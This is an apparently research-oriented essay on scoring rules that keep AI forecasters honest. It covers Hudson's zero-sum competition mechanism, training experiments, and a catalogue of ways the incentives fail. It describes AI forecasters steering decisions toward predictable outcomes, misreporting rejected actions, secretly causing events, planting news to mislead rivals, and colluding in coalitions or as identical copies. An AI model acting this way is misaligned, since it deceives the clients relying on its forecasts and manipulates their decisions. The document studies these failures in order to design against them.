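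In equilibrium, a forecaster can still misreport a rejected action, within limits. If its error is too large, a rival can exaggerate the same action just enough to have it chosen and still score better. Suppose the rejected action has a true chance of success of 0.45 and the best action has 0.5. A rival could get the weaker action chosen by reporting slightly over 0.5, an error of about 0.05, so the first forecaster's error can't be much larger than that. Forecasts are therefore accurate for actions nearly as good as the best, but can be far off for much worse ones. If the rejected action's true chance is 0.25, the Brier score permits any report from 0 to 0.5. The log score penalizes false near-certainty more heavily and rules out reports below about 0.08.

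Hudson also describes a decision rule that makes honesty strictly optimal for every action. The decision maker takes an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Any lie that a rival doesn't share may therefore be tested against the outcome. But this works only if honest forecasters agree perfectly. If one reports 0.250 for a terrible action and the other reports 0.251, the rule may require the decision maker to take it.

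### Averages and lotteries

In practice, a decision maker may find it hard to rely only on the more favourable forecast. If one adviser gives an operation a 90% chance of success and another gives it 20%, few surgeons would ignore the second. Hudson therefore proves a version of the result for a decision maker who averages the forecasts. It requires exactly two forecasters and a decision maker whose preferences satisfy the independence axiom, meaning that mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion does not change which one is preferred. Anyone who maximises an expected value satisfies this axiom. On the project's Manifund funding page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, Hudson describes averaging as much easier to use with a human decision maker.

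Averaging the forecasts gives less protection against dishonest reports than believing the more favourable one. Suppose two actions have chances of success of 0.5 and 0.3, and the rival is honest. A forecaster who reports 0 for the first action and 0.3 for the second brings the averages to 0.25 and 0.3, so the decision maker takes the worse action. The forecaster's report for that action is accurate, so its score neither falls nor rises. The theorem still holds, because the rival could punish the lie by lowering its own forecast for the second action. But a forecaster with a slight outside reason to prefer the second action could lie in this way without losing any score. If the decision maker believed the more favourable forecast, the same forecaster would have to report more than 0.5 for the second action and would lose at least 0.04.

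With three or more forecasters, averaging their reports can also let a shared error persist. Suppose two actions have chances of 0.9 and 0.8, and all three forecasters report 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Even if one of them changes its reports to 1 and 0, the averages become 0.33 and 0.53 and the decision maker still takes the second action, so no forecaster can profit from correcting the error alone. Two of them together could, and Hudson notes that the theorem extends to larger groups if forecasters can form coalitions. A developer may not want to rely on coalitions, since forecasters might also use them to coordinate on false reports.

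The decision maker can also pick one forecaster at random and take the action that its forecasts favour. Hudson proves that this rule is also quasi-strictly proper with two or more forecasters. Suppose the true chances are 0.5 under the first action and 0.25 under the second, and one forecaster reports 0.2 for the first action while its rival is honest. Half the time, the decision maker follows the dishonest forecaster and takes the second action, and that forecaster earns zero. The other half of the time, the decision maker follows the honest rival and takes the first action, and the dishonest forecaster loses 0.09. Its average loss is 0.045.

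A decision maker may also want reliable forecasts for actions it doesn't take. Hudson gives the example of training an AI system that proposes many possible actions. Only one proposal can go ahead, so the developer grades the rest by their predicted results. If the predictions favoured easily predictable actions, the system would learn to propose those instead of good ones.

The decision maker can meet this need by choosing at random from a limited set of actions, such as all those whose more favourable forecast is within ten percentage points of the best. In every equilibrium under this rule, the forecasts for the actions in the draw are accurate, and the draw has the same actions and probabilities as it would if the decision maker knew the truth. The theorem covers any method of drawing that meets three mild conditions. Improving an action's forecast must not remove that action from the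 draw, worsening it must not remove other actions, and changing an excluded action's forecast must not affect the draw as long as that action stays excluded.

Unlike Chen and colleagues' remedy, this method never requires the decision maker to risk taking an action it would find unacceptable. It also doesn't need to divide scores by the probability of the chosen action, because each forecaster expects a score of zero whichever action is drawn.

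### Searching through many actions

Conditional forecasts prevent manipulation only if the actions are specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about the dishes. If a forecaster predicts that the diner won't enjoy the meal at one restaurant, the diner might order something cheap there, which could help make the forecast come true. Describing actions in more detail prevents this but produces an enormous number of actions.

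The decision maker can avoid comparing every action by dividing the actions into two halves and asking what will happen if it continues the search in each half. It keeps the half with the better forecast and repeats, so a thousand actions take ten rounds. The forecasts are meaningful because everyone can reason backwards from the last round, where two actions remain and the main theorem applies. The forecasters know which action would be chosen from each half, so a forecast for the half is a forecast for that action. The rewards must have an expected value of zero in every round, or the forecasters would care which questions come next.

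In principle, the decision maker needs only one comparison to find the best action. It first asks a separate forecaster, under ordinary absolute scoring, which action it will end up taking. It then asks the rivals to compare that action with all the others as a group. If the named action isn't the best, the group looks better, the decision maker rejects the named action, and the first forecaster is wrong, so that forecaster scores highest by naming the best action. This moves the search to the forecasters, who have to know how the best of perhaps a million alternatives would turn out.

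Hudson reports on Manifund having shown that the same approach can avoid the problem in decision markets, a result the published paper leaves out for lack of space. A market that paired traders in zero-sum contests would no longer need the subsidy or the random choice, but it would differ little from asking two experts.

### Whether another score would do

Hudson proves that only one kind of symmetric joint scoring rule can be quasi-strictly proper for every possible set of preferences over outcomes, given a suitable decision rule. It is a zero-sum joint score based on a strictly proper rule, plus any amount that depends only on the rivals' reports, such as a fixed fee for taking part.

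Hudson concludes that incentives for honest advice are unlikely to arise by accident, so a developer has to build them in. That follows if the incentives must guarantee honesty in every decision. But in many decisions, a forecaster under absolute scoring has no reason to lie. For example, if one action has a 95% chance of success and the alternative has a 50% chance, the forecaster and the decision maker both want the first.

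The theorem doesn't exclude rules that treat outcomes differently, such as the bonus for good outcomes. It also doesn't exclude Chen and colleagues' method, in which scores depend on the probability of each action and the decision maker sometimes takes a worse action on purpose.

### Training with competition

Hudson's experiments used the artificial decision problem described earlier, in which ordinary training taught a forecaster to steer decisions and two kinds of competition prevented it. Eight numbers described the situation for each decision. A neural network with random weights used these numbers and the chosen action, one of eight, to set the true probabilities of eight outcomes. The decision maker had randomly generated preferences and chose by softmax, a formula that favours actions that look better but gives every action some chance. When two forecasts differed, it used the more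 favourable one. The forecasters trained on the log score.

Competition and ordinary training differed by a statistically significant amount, both in accuracy and in how well the decision maker did by its own standards. With competition, forecasts were slightly more accurate for the chosen actions than for the rest. The actions that the decision maker preferred tended to have more predictable results, so this gap was not a sign of steering.

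A second experiment started with a forecaster that had already learned to manipulate the choice and tested three ways of training it to stop. Two were the same kinds of competition as before, one against an identical copy and the other between two dropout forecasts. The third kept ordinary absolute scoring but blocked the part of the training signal that ran through the decision, which amounts to training on past events that the forecast can't affect.

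All three reduced the manipulation. The identical copy performed much like the blocked signal, and the algebra shows why. Write d for the probability of an action, S for the model's expected score on it and B for the rival's. The forecaster's expected reward is the sum of d(S − B) over the actions, and a small change in its forecasts changes this sum in two ways:

sum of d × (change in S) + sum of (change in d) × (S − B).

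The first sum rewards accuracy and the second rewards steering. When a forecaster competes against an identical copy, S − B is zero for every action, so only the first sum remains, as if the developer had blocked the second.

The dropout version removed manipulation faster and ended with more accurate forecasts and better decisions. Its advantage was statistically significant over the blocked signal but not over the identical copy. Hudson suggests that small differences between the forecasts help because a forecaster gains when the decision maker takes an action it predicts more accurately than its rival. Neglected actions would then be tested more often, and forecasts about them corrected more. In an earlier version of the paper, from December 2024, Hudson guessed that the result came from training on a wider range of actions. This is compatible with the later explanation, but the cause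 remains unsettled.

If the later explanation is right, the incentive that helped in training is a mild incentive to steer the decision. When the two forecasts differ, S − B is not zero, and each forecaster has an incentive to steer the decision maker toward actions on which it outscores its rival. With dropout, neither forecast has a lasting advantage, so the effect should be small and change direction often. It could be larger and more consistent between rivals with lasting differences in what they know.

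Hudson found no major differences in the results after repeating the experiments with changes such as averaging the forecasts, using the Brier score, adding more forecasters, training first on past data, and limiting the random draw to actions with above-median expected value. The last change matters because softmax gives every action some chance of being taken, whereas the main theorem concerns a decision maker who never takes a rejected action. Even with this change, actions are still chosen at random, so the experiments don't directly test the deterministic rule.

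The forecasters in these experiments were also much simpler than the AI systems now on sale. They produced lists of probabilities and had no other way to affect events. The results therefore provide little evidence about a language model that works out for itself how its advice will influence a client. Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, especially with real data.

### One adviser to recommend and another to forecast

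Caspar Oesterheld, who helped derive the error bounds for performative forecasts, has asked whether two equally informed forecasters need to compete. The decision maker could instead give them different jobs. The first recommends an action and is paid in proportion to how good the outcome is, so it does best by recommending the action with the highest expected value. The second forecasts the result of the recommended action and receives an ordinary proper score. It does best by forecasting honestly, because its report doesn't affect which action is chosen. Unlike Hudson's theorem, this arrangement works even if the two advisers have different information.

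The mechanism's proponents replied that paying the first adviser requires the decision maker to specify what it values. If people could do that reliably, they could train an AI system to pursue those values directly and would have less need for forecasts. Oesterheld answered that the decision maker only has to judge the outcome that occurs, without writing down its values in advance. Hudson's mechanism requires it to compare whole probability distributions, which are enormous for a realistic decision. Oesterheld also worried that relying on these comparisons would reward forecasters for finding actions whose distributions look good to a human judge, whether or not they are good.

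Judging only the outcome also has a weakness because, as Hudson points out, an outcome can change the decision maker's values or its ability to report them. An adviser whose reward depends on a later rating gains from anything that raises the rating, including flattery or threats. Oesterheld's scheme gives the first adviser a stake in the outcome by design, so the scheme is only as safe as the ratings. The second adviser can't influence the choice, but its score still contains G, so it would gain from making the result more predictable in other ways. Under the zero-sum joint score, equally informed forecasters have neither incentive.

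Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who worked on the early version of the mechanism, identified one case that competition can handle and the division of labour can't, which is when preferences depend on the whole distribution of outcomes and not just on an average. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally suitable patients, and thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to choose between them. If it pays its adviser x when the first patient gets the kidney and y when the second does, recommending the coin toss earns (x + y)/2 on average. That is never more than the larger of x and y, so no choice of payments makes the coin toss the adviser's single best recommendation. In Hudson's mechanism, the hospital reads honest forecasts for all three options and takes the one it prefers. If the forecasts for an option differed, the hospital would have to believe the more favourable one rather than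 average them, because a preference for the coin toss violates the independence axiom.

Oesterheld doesn't consider this advantage very important, since he finds it much more plausible that a decision maker wants to maximise an expected value. For such a decision maker, the choice between the two schemes depends mainly on whether it is easier to find forecasters with the same information or to judge outcomes in a way an adviser can't corrupt.

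## When does scoring against rivals stop rewarding honesty?

Hudson's theorems assume forecasters who all know the true chances, act alone and care only about their expected score. Real AI forecasters will know different things, may belong to the same owner, and can often do more than report forecasts. Each of these differences brings back some reason to lie or to influence events, though sometimes only a weak one.

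### Unequal information

A forecaster's expected relative score is its rival's expected error minus its own, so it scores highest on questions its rival knows least about. If the forecaster knows that an event has a 0.9 chance and its rival says 0.5, its expected advantage under the Brier score is 0.16. If both know a question equally well, the expected advantage is zero. A forecaster whose advice affects which of these questions gets resolved therefore has a reason to steer the decision toward the one its rival knows less about.

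Suppose a decision maker follows Hudson's rule of believing the more favourable forecast. One action has a 0.9 chance of success, which only the first forecaster knows, while its rival thinks the chance is 0.5. The other action has a 0.95 chance, which both know. If both are honest, the decision maker takes the better action and neither forecaster outscores the other. If the first forecaster instead reports 0.96 for the weaker action, the decision maker takes that one. The first forecaster is then off by 0.06 and its rival by 0.4, so the first forecaster's score is the difference in squared errors, 0.16 − 0.0036, or about 0.156. The decision maker's chance of success falls from 0.95 to 0.9.

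In this set-up, the lie benefits the forecaster only if the overstatement is smaller than the rival's error, which limits the damage. If the rival's estimate had been within two points of the truth, no lie that benefited the forecaster could have lowered the decision maker's chance of success by more than two points. Similar knowledge may therefore be nearly as good as identical knowledge, although this assumes that the rival is honest and knows the better action's chance exactly.

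Private information can also make honesty a poor strategy for a forecaster that is not trying to steer. Its report on an action is scored only if the decision maker takes that action, which depends on what the rival knows. Suppose two forecasters have each checked a different condition for a project. The project has a 0.8 chance of success if both conditions hold, 0.5 if one holds and 0.2 if neither does. Each condition has an even chance of holding, and the alternative to the project has a known 0.6 chance of success.

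A forecaster that finds its own condition has failed believes the project has a 0.35 chance. But if both forecasters are honest, the decision maker will take the project only when the rival has good news and reports 0.65. In that case the true chance is 0.5, and the alternative would have been the better choice. An honest report of 0.35 scores zero on average, while a report of 0.5 scores about 0.011.

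After a long search, Hudson doubts that any scoring rule and decision rule can ensure honesty when forecasters have private information. Hudson leaves the problem open and suggests studying how forecasters learn each other's information over time. One conjecture is that if forecasters start from the same beliefs and repeatedly publish their forecasts, some rule might lead them to the beliefs they would hold if they pooled everything they knew. But a forecaster could lie in an early round to mislead its rivals, then benefit from their mistakes later.

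The best practical response so far is to use one model for both forecasters. In Hudson's experiments, dropout produced two slightly different forecasts from the same network. If the two copies' errors have equal variance on any given action, each copy's expected lead over the other is zero for every action, so neither gains by steering the choice of action. This holds even if both copies are far less accurate on some actions than on others, but it requires that a copy can't detect when it happens to be the more accurate one.

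Hudson worries less about the shared-information assumption when both forecasters are inside one model, and the dropout runs produced no dishonesty. But we can learn little from those runs about rivals with different data or different developers. The method also doesn't give a client a second opinion, because two copies of one model have the same blind spots.

### Events that only one forecaster foresees

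A forecaster can create private information as well as discover it. In the example from earlier sections, a forecaster secretly raises an event's chance to 0.9 while its rival still reports 0.3. Under relative scoring, a forecaster can gain from its influence without making the event more predictable for anyone else.

Suppose two forecasters both know that an event has a 0.9 chance of happening. One secretly arranges for a coin toss to decide the event, looks at the coin, and reports the result with certainty, while its rival still reports 0.9. The manipulator leads by 0.01 if the event happens and by 0.81 if it doesn't, so its average lead is 0.41. Under absolute scoring, the same manipulation would have gained it only 0.09. Even if the rival knows about the coin toss and reports 0.5 because it can't see the result, the manipulator leads by 0.25.

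Absolute scoring rewards a forecaster when the world is predictable, but relative scoring against an uninformed rival rewards it only when it can predict what the rival cannot. Its relative score would be zero on a coin toss that neither could predict, because both would report 0.5.

For the same reason, a forecaster gains by making its rival's forecasts worse. If the true chance is 0.3 and the forecaster plants a news story that moves the rival's forecast from 0.3 to 0.5, the forecaster gains 0.04 without learning anything. Absolute scoring does not reward this.

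The natural fix is to show the rival everything the forecaster does before the rival reports. A rival who sees the coin, or the log of the forecaster's actions, reports the same probability, and the forecaster loses its lead. Zero-sum scoring gives the rival a reason to look, because a rival who uncovers the trick recovers everything it would have lost. How well this works depends on whether the rival can understand what it sees, which is harder if the forecaster acts through many small steps that are each innocent on their own.

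### Acting after the reports are in

Once two forecasters have reported different numbers, each has a stake in its own forecast coming true, proportional to the gap between the two forecasts. If they agree, neither has this stake, but a forecaster that can act later may choose to disagree.

Suppose both forecasters believe an event has a 0.3 chance, and one can move that chance by up to 20 percentage points after the reports close. If that forecaster reports 0.3, it has no stake in the outcome and so no reason to act. If it reports 0.5 and then raises the chance to 0.5, it gains 0.04. In general, a planned shift of size δ yields δ² under the Brier score. If the effort of shifting the chance reduces the forecaster's net gain by k per unit of probability, the plan is worthwhile only when δ is larger than k. Near-agreement therefore protects against forecasters with little power over events,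 but much less against those with a lot.

The simplest remedy is to use forecasters that can only report. Where that isn't practical, an organiser can keep reports open until shortly before the outcome, so that rivals can respond to a visible attempt to change it. But open reports also let forecasters copy or mislead each other.

Payments could in principle remove the motive to influence outcomes. In their abstract, Shi and colleagues give two examples of the danger. A market on terrorist attacks might reward an attack, and a company's market on a product launch might reward sabotage. They found that the cost of safe payments can grow in proportion to the number of participants, and they found a similar result for cases where the organiser is unsure of its own interests or participants can take only certain actions.

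### Coalitions

So far each forecaster has pursued its own reward. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, show that a group of forecasters who disagree can make a riskless profit by agreeing on a common report. The forecasters are risk-neutral and scored by a strictly proper rule, so each would report honestly if it acted alone.

*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example with three forecasters who believe the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. The table shows the sum of their absolute Brier scores.

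| Reports | Total if it rains | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 (honest) | −0.62 | −1.22 |
| 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 | −0.48 | −1.08 |

The group gains 0.14 whatever the weather, and can divide the gain so that every member is better off. The gain is the sum of the squared distances between the members' beliefs and their average, so it grows quickly with disagreement. Chun and Shachter note that forecasters who believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much by both reporting 0.5 as forecasters who believe 0.4 and 0.6.

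Scoring against rivals reduces this profit but doesn't remove it. In the weighted-score wagering mechanism, a coalition keeps a fraction of the profit equal to the outsiders' share of all wagers. If the three forecasters above face three outsiders and everyone wagers 1, the coalition keeps half of 0.14, which is 0.07, and the outsiders together lose the same amount. With six forecasters, Hudson's zero-sum joint score is 6/5 times the weighted-score payoff, so the coalition gains 0.084.

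With many forecasters and equal wagers, a coalition's total profit is largest when it holds half the wagers, though members who care about profit per member would prefer a smaller group. Forecasters need not know they belong to a coalition. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each forecaster what its own report would have earned, and submits the average forecast on behalf of them all. The portal profits whenever its users disagree, even if its operator knows nothing about the question. A company that enters several AI models in one contest could do the same.

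The client then sees a consensus that doesn't exist. In the rain example, any common report between about 55% and 64% would be profitable under absolute scoring, so the client can't recover the forecasters' beliefs, or even their exact average, from the report. Chun and Shachter point out one harmless case, in which the client uses the Brier score and wants only the weighted average that the coalition reports.

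With two forecasters and zero-sum rewards, riskless collusion is impossible because the total is always zero. For three or more, Chun and Shachter thought a strictly proper rule that prevents it "seems unlikely" to exist. Neyman and Roughgarden found one. Scaled to the Brier score used here, it gives each of n forecasters

own score − (n − 1)² × score of the others' average report + k × probability which that average gave to the outcome,

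where k is a constant that must be either negative or large. A coalition's total then depends only on the average of its members' reports, so replacing disagreement with a false consensus earns nothing. Any change in the average lowers the total under at least one outcome.

This protection conflicts with the purpose of relative scoring. Suppose three forecasters know the true chance q and report it. The first two terms give each of them −q(1 − q) + 4q(1 − q), and the third has an expected value of k(1 − 2q(1 − q)). Together they come to

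(3 − 2k)q(1 − q) + k.

The reward is independent of q only if k is 1.5, but the proof covers only values of k that are below 0 or at least 8. Forecasters gain by making events less predictable when k is negative and more predictable when k is large. The same holds for more than two forecasters, so no rule covered by the theorem both stops riskless collusion and leaves honest, equally informed forecasters indifferent to outcomes.

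The rule also prevents only collusion that is profitable under every outcome. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis that returns to the problem, considers forecasters who are all certain that an event will happen. With three forecasters and k just below zero, each earns about zero for reporting that certainty. If all three report that the event is impossible, each expects to earn 3. The proof doesn't cover this collusion because the forecasters would lose if the event didn't happen, but that risk would hardly deter forecasters who are certain that it will. The thesis leaves open whether a strictly proper rule can prevent groups from raising their expected total in this way. It also shows that if every member expects a misreport to raise the group's total, the members can always divide the money so that each expects to gain.

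### When every forecaster cooperates

Under zero-sum scoring, a coalition of all the forecasters earns a total of zero whatever it reports, so lying neither raises nor lowers its total. If the members have some other reason to lie, such as wanting a particular decision, the scoring gives them no collective incentive not to.

Such a coalition is hard to hold together if its members are strangers. If they all agree to report 0.5 when the true chance is 0.3, any member who secretly reports 0.3 beats the rest by 0.04 on average. The coalition is easier to sustain among forecasters that meet repeatedly, share an owner or can inspect each other's reasoning.

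Adding one outsider restores some of the penalty for misreporting. Suppose nine forecasters share the same beliefs and act as one, and a tenth reports independently. If all nine misreport by e, their Brier scores fall by a total of 9e². Under the joint score, the nine together lose only one ninth of this, or e². The penalty is weak, but honesty is again their best policy. To remove the group's interest in the outcome, the outsider must also be well informed, because an ignorant outsider acts like a fixed baseline.

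In a subsidised market scoring rule, traders who all cooperate are in effect a single forecaster scored against the opening price. They report honestly when they can't affect the event, but when they can, they have the same incentive to influence it as that forecaster would.

### Identical copies

Two copies of one model could cooperate without communicating. Suppose one copy expects the other to make the same report it does. Its expected reward for any report p is then S(p, q) − S(p, q), which is zero. The reward gives it no reason to choose an honest report over any other, so even a slight preference about the outcome could determine what it reports.

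The main counter-argument is that, in Hudson's version with an identical copy, the trainer holds the copy's forecast fixed while updating the model. Suppose the true chance is 0.3 and both report 0.5. With the copy's report fixed at 0.5, the slope of the model's expected Brier reward is 2(0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4, the same as under absolute scoring, so the update pushes the model's report down towards 0.3. The trainer then copies the updated model and repeats the process. A dishonest forecast shared by both can't last long, because the trainer rewards movement towards the truth at every step.

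If the trainer let both forecasts change together when computing the update, the slope would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Reinforcement learning needs some variety in the answers, because two copies that always answer 0.5 always earn zero, and the trainer has nothing to reinforce. If one copy answers 0.5 and the other answers 0.4, the second leads by 0.03 and the trainer reinforces that answer.

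The argument also concerns what training rewards, but a trained model might still reason about its twin once in use. Hudson's answer relies on causal decision theory, which evaluates an option only by what it causes. A copy that reasons this way treats its twin's forecast as beyond its control, so it still expects to lose by misreporting. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that models reason this way and continue to do so. The networks in the experiments were too simple to think about their twins, so the results don't show what a capable language model would do.

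### Forecasts that hardly count

Under Hudson's main mechanism, forecasters can give false forecasts about rejected actions, and even those who don't want to deceive have little reason to make these forecasts carefully.

In the earlier example, research that moved an estimate from 30% to either 10% or 50% improved the score by 0.04 on average. If the event concerns an action that the decision maker has only a 1% chance of taking, the same research improves the score by only 0.0004 on average. A forecaster that pays for its own computing time would skip it. If the decision maker never takes inferior actions, a forecaster needs to study a poor action only enough to be sure that no rival could gain by promoting it. Dividing the score by the probability of selection, as Chen and colleagues do, restores the full value of the research, but the decision maker must then sometimes carry out bad actions.

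Small errors can matter much more under some decision rules than others. Suppose every forecast is within one percentage point of the truth. If the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast, or averages the forecasts, the action taken is at most two points worse than the best one, because the best action can look at most one point worse than it is and another action at most one point better. The rule that tests any disagreement has no such limit, as the previous section showed.

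When there are many actions, a decision maker who believes the more favourable forecast for each one will tend to choose an action whose forecast is too high. Suppose 100 actions are equally good and two forecasters make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points. The highest of their 200 forecasts will be about 14 points too high on average. The forecaster who made it will usually score worse than its rival, so both forecasters have reason to lower all their forecasts. If the decision maker instead averages the two forecasts for each action and chooses the action with the highest average, the expected overestimate falls to about nine points.

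### Rewards that are not proportional to the score

The proofs that relative scoring rewards honesty assume that a forecaster maximises its expected score. A risk-averse forecaster would accept a lower average reward in exchange for less risk, and under relative scoring it can reduce its risk by moving its report towards its rival's.

To see how far it would move, suppose the forecaster values a reward R at −e^(−2R), a standard formula for risk aversion. Such a forecaster would pay about 0.22 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 0.5. If it believes q and its rival reports b, its best report p under the Brier score satisfies

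log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) − 4(p − b).

The last term is proportional to the stake. A risk-averse forecaster that believes the probability is 0.8 does best to report 0.8 if its rival also reports 0.8, about 0.67 if the rival reports 0.5, and about 0.52 if the rival reports 0.2. If two such forecasters believe 0.8 and 0.2 and anticipate each other's reports, they would report about 0.61 and 0.39, and the client would see a much smaller disagreement than actually exists.

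Risk aversion does no harm if the rivals agree, which is an advantage over absolute scoring. An organiser can also reduce the effect of risk aversion by spreading the reward over many small, independent questions, or by awarding chances to win a fixed prize, as in the lottery of Witkowski and colleagues.

Keeping only the best performer encourages risk-taking, as contests with ranking prizes do. AI developers do this whenever they test several versions of a model and release the one with the top score. Suppose 20 versions forecast independent events, each with a 0.7 chance of happening. Nineteen report 0.7 every time and one reports 0.8. The version reporting 0.8 has the worst expected score, but it comes first about 34% of the time after 25 questions, 11% after 100 and 1% after 400, compared with 5% if all the versions were equally likely to win. Subtracting the other versions' average from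 each version's score makes no difference, since it doesn't change the ranking. A developer who selects this way needs several hundred independent questions before honest reporting gives a version the better chance of coming first, and more if the exaggeration is smaller.

The table sets each failure beside the condition it violates and the mechanisms it affects.

| Failure | Condition violated | Mechanisms affected |
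|---|---|---|
| Steering towards matters that the rival knows less about | Forecasters have the same information | Hudson's decision mechanism; decision markets |
| Secretly causing an event, or misleading a rival | Rivals learn of any change in the chances before they report | All forms of relative scoring |
| Acting after reports close | Nobody can change the outcome once reports are fixed | All forms of relative scoring, most strongly where forecasts differ |
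| Coalition of some forecasters | Each forecaster pursues only its own reward | Zero-sum joint scores and weighted-score wagering with three or more forecasters; market scoring rules for some orders of trading |
| Coalition of all forecasters | At least one rival reports independently | Zero-sum joint scores and weighted-score wagering leave lies unpunished; subsidised markets reward influence |
| Identical copies that expect to match | A forecaster treats its rival's report as fixed | Zero-sum joint scores between copies of one model |
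| Careless or false forecasts for rejected actions | Every forecast has a real chance of facing a test | Hudson's main mechanism; decision markets that always take the best-looking action |
| Small errors that lead to bad actions | Honest forecasters agree exactly | The rule that tests any disagreement |
| Risk aversion | Forecasters maximise their expected score | Wagers, markets and joint scores with large rewards; lotteries for a fixed prize are exempt |
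| Selecting only the best performer | Reward is proportional to the score | Ranked contests; selection among versions of a model |

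## Can a single forecaster be made indifferent to outcomes?

A rival's score on an event contains the same G(q) as the forecaster's own, so subtracting the rival's score removes the reward for predictable outcomes. But a developer may have no rival that knows enough, or none that it can trust not to collude. With a single forecaster, the developer can estimate G(q) from repeated outcomes and subtract it, reward the forecaster more for outcomes the client wants, or train the forecaster so that it gains nothing by changing an event.

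### Scoring against repeated outcomes

An expected score is G(q) − D(q, p), so a reward of −D(q, p) alone would encourage only accuracy. The scorer would need to know q to calculate D exactly, and would then not need a forecast. But a forecaster that maximises its expected reward responds only to the average reward, so even a noisy estimate of D is enough if it is right on average. Boeken and colleagues prove that this method, divergence scoring, makes an accurate forecast the best report whenever one exists.

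For the Brier score, two outcomes are enough. Suppose an event can happen on two independent occasions, each time with chance q, and the forecaster gives one forecast p for both. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the event happens on that occasion and 0 if it does not. The scorer pays

−(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Because the occasions are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so the expected payment is −(q − p)². If the true chance p is 0.3 and the forecaster reports q = 0.3, the payment is −0.49 when the event happens twice, 0.21 when it happens once and −0.09 when it never happens, which averages to zero. A report of 0.5 would earn −0.04 on average. A forecaster that made the event certain and reported 1 would earn zero every time, which is no more than the honest report of 0.3 earns on average.

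The formula is equivalent to the average of the two Brier scores, plus half a point if the outcomes differ. They differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so the bonus adds q(1 − q) on average, which equals −G(q). Making the bonus depend on two outcomes lets it flatten the curve G, which a bonus based on a single outcome could only tilt.

The forecast's own influence on the event no longer matters either. If announcing p makes the event's chance f(p) on both occasions, the expected payment is −(f(p) − p)², which is highest at a fixed point, where f(p) = p, however strong the influence. By contrast, against a rival who had already reported, honesty was the best reply only if the forecaster's influence was below one half.

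With n outcomes, of which a proportion p̂ are "yes", Boeken and colleagues estimate the squared error as

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

This is the average of the two-outcome product over all pairs. A similar formula for forecasts of quantities uses the distances between pairs of outcomes. The log score has no exact version for any fixed number of outcomes, because with n outcomes the average value of any payment is a polynomial in q, and the log score's G is not.

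Boeken and colleagues turned to repeated outcomes after proving that ordinary scores fail for conditional forecasts in general. Their theorem allows the decision maker to follow any rule but assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, so an accurate forecast always exists. It covers every score, including the Brier and log scores, under which a slightly wrong forecast for an action with a predictable outcome can beat an accurate forecast for an action with an unpredictable one. For any such score, there is a decision rule under which the forecaster scores best by misreporting its forecast for the action that the decision maker then takes.

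Suppose two actions have chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25, and the decision maker takes the second only if its forecast is at least 0.4 and the forecast for the first is at most 0.4. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.4 for both, the decision maker takes the second action and the expected score rises to −0.21, although the forecast for that action is 15 percentage points too high. If the decision maker picks at random a third of the time, the dishonest report still has the better expected score, about −0.22 compared with −0.24 for honesty. Under divergence scoring with the original decision rule, the expected score would be zero for the honest report and −0.0225 for the dishonest one.

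Boeken and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data from the version with random picks, comparing accurate forecasts with forecasts 20 points too high in samples of 2 to 46 outcomes. The estimator was right on average at every sample size. A simpler estimator, which treats the observed proportion as the true chance, was biased in small samples. That bias equals q(1 − q)/n, so with ten outcomes for an action, a tenth of the original reward for predictability remains.

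The payments are noisy in small samples. Reporting a 70% chance for an event with a 50% chance lowers the forecaster's average payment by 0.04. The standard deviation of an honest forecaster's payment is 0.25 with a sample of two outcomes, 0.037 with ten and 0.008 with 46.

The outcomes must also be independent, and a forecaster with direct influence could make them dependent. If it can make the event happen on exactly one of the two occasions, it can report 0.5 and score 0.25 for certain. A scorer also can't just pair similar events. If one patient has a 10% chance of missing an appointment and another has a 50% chance, a forecast of 30% for both scores 0.04 on average, more than an accurate forecast for two identical patients.

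Even with independent outcomes, a forecaster is fully indifferent only if it knows the chance of the event. Suppose it thinks the chance is the same on both occasions and is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Its best report is 30%, and it expects to lose 0.04. It can avoid this loss by finding out which figure is right, or by forcing the chance to a value it chooses.

Many important events, such as a run on a particular bank this month, allow no second draw. A rival forecaster's score can replace the missing outcome. If the rival is honest and fully informed, its score has an expected value of exactly G(q), and the scorer needs only one outcome to calculate that score.

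### Paying for outcomes that the client wants

The theorem of Boeken and colleagues covers any decision rule. A client that always takes the action that looks best by its own values can align the forecaster's interests with its own by paying more for better outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask which payments lead an expert to recommend the best action and forecast its result honestly. They prove that, in forecasts of the result, such payments can strictly reward accuracy only about the recommended action's expected value to the client.

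Any reward for further detail favours actions with predictable results. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten outcomes with equal probability, and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score that gives 1 for a perfect forecast, an honest expert expects a score of 0.1 if it recommends the best action and 1 if it recommends the other.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every suitable payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. For example, suppose a full share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the client sells it in tiny pieces at prices that rise evenly from 0 to 1 per share. An expert who thinks the chance of success is μ buys every piece priced below μ. It pays μ²/2 for a fraction μ of the share and expects a profit of μ²/2. The amount it buys reveals μ, and its expected profit rises with μ, so it recommends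 the action most likely to succeed. This payment is half the sum of the Brier score and a bonus of 1 for success, the combination whose honest score was q² in the earlier discussion of bonuses.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call a scoring rule principal-aligned if a forecaster never gains from an action that harms the client. For a yes-or-no event that the client wants, an honest forecaster's expected score G must therefore never fall as the event's probability q rises. Under the Brier score with a bonus b added if the event happens, G has slope 2q − 1 + b, which is lowest at q = 0, so b must be at least 1. A smaller bonus leaves the forecaster with a reason to prevent events that are already unlikely.

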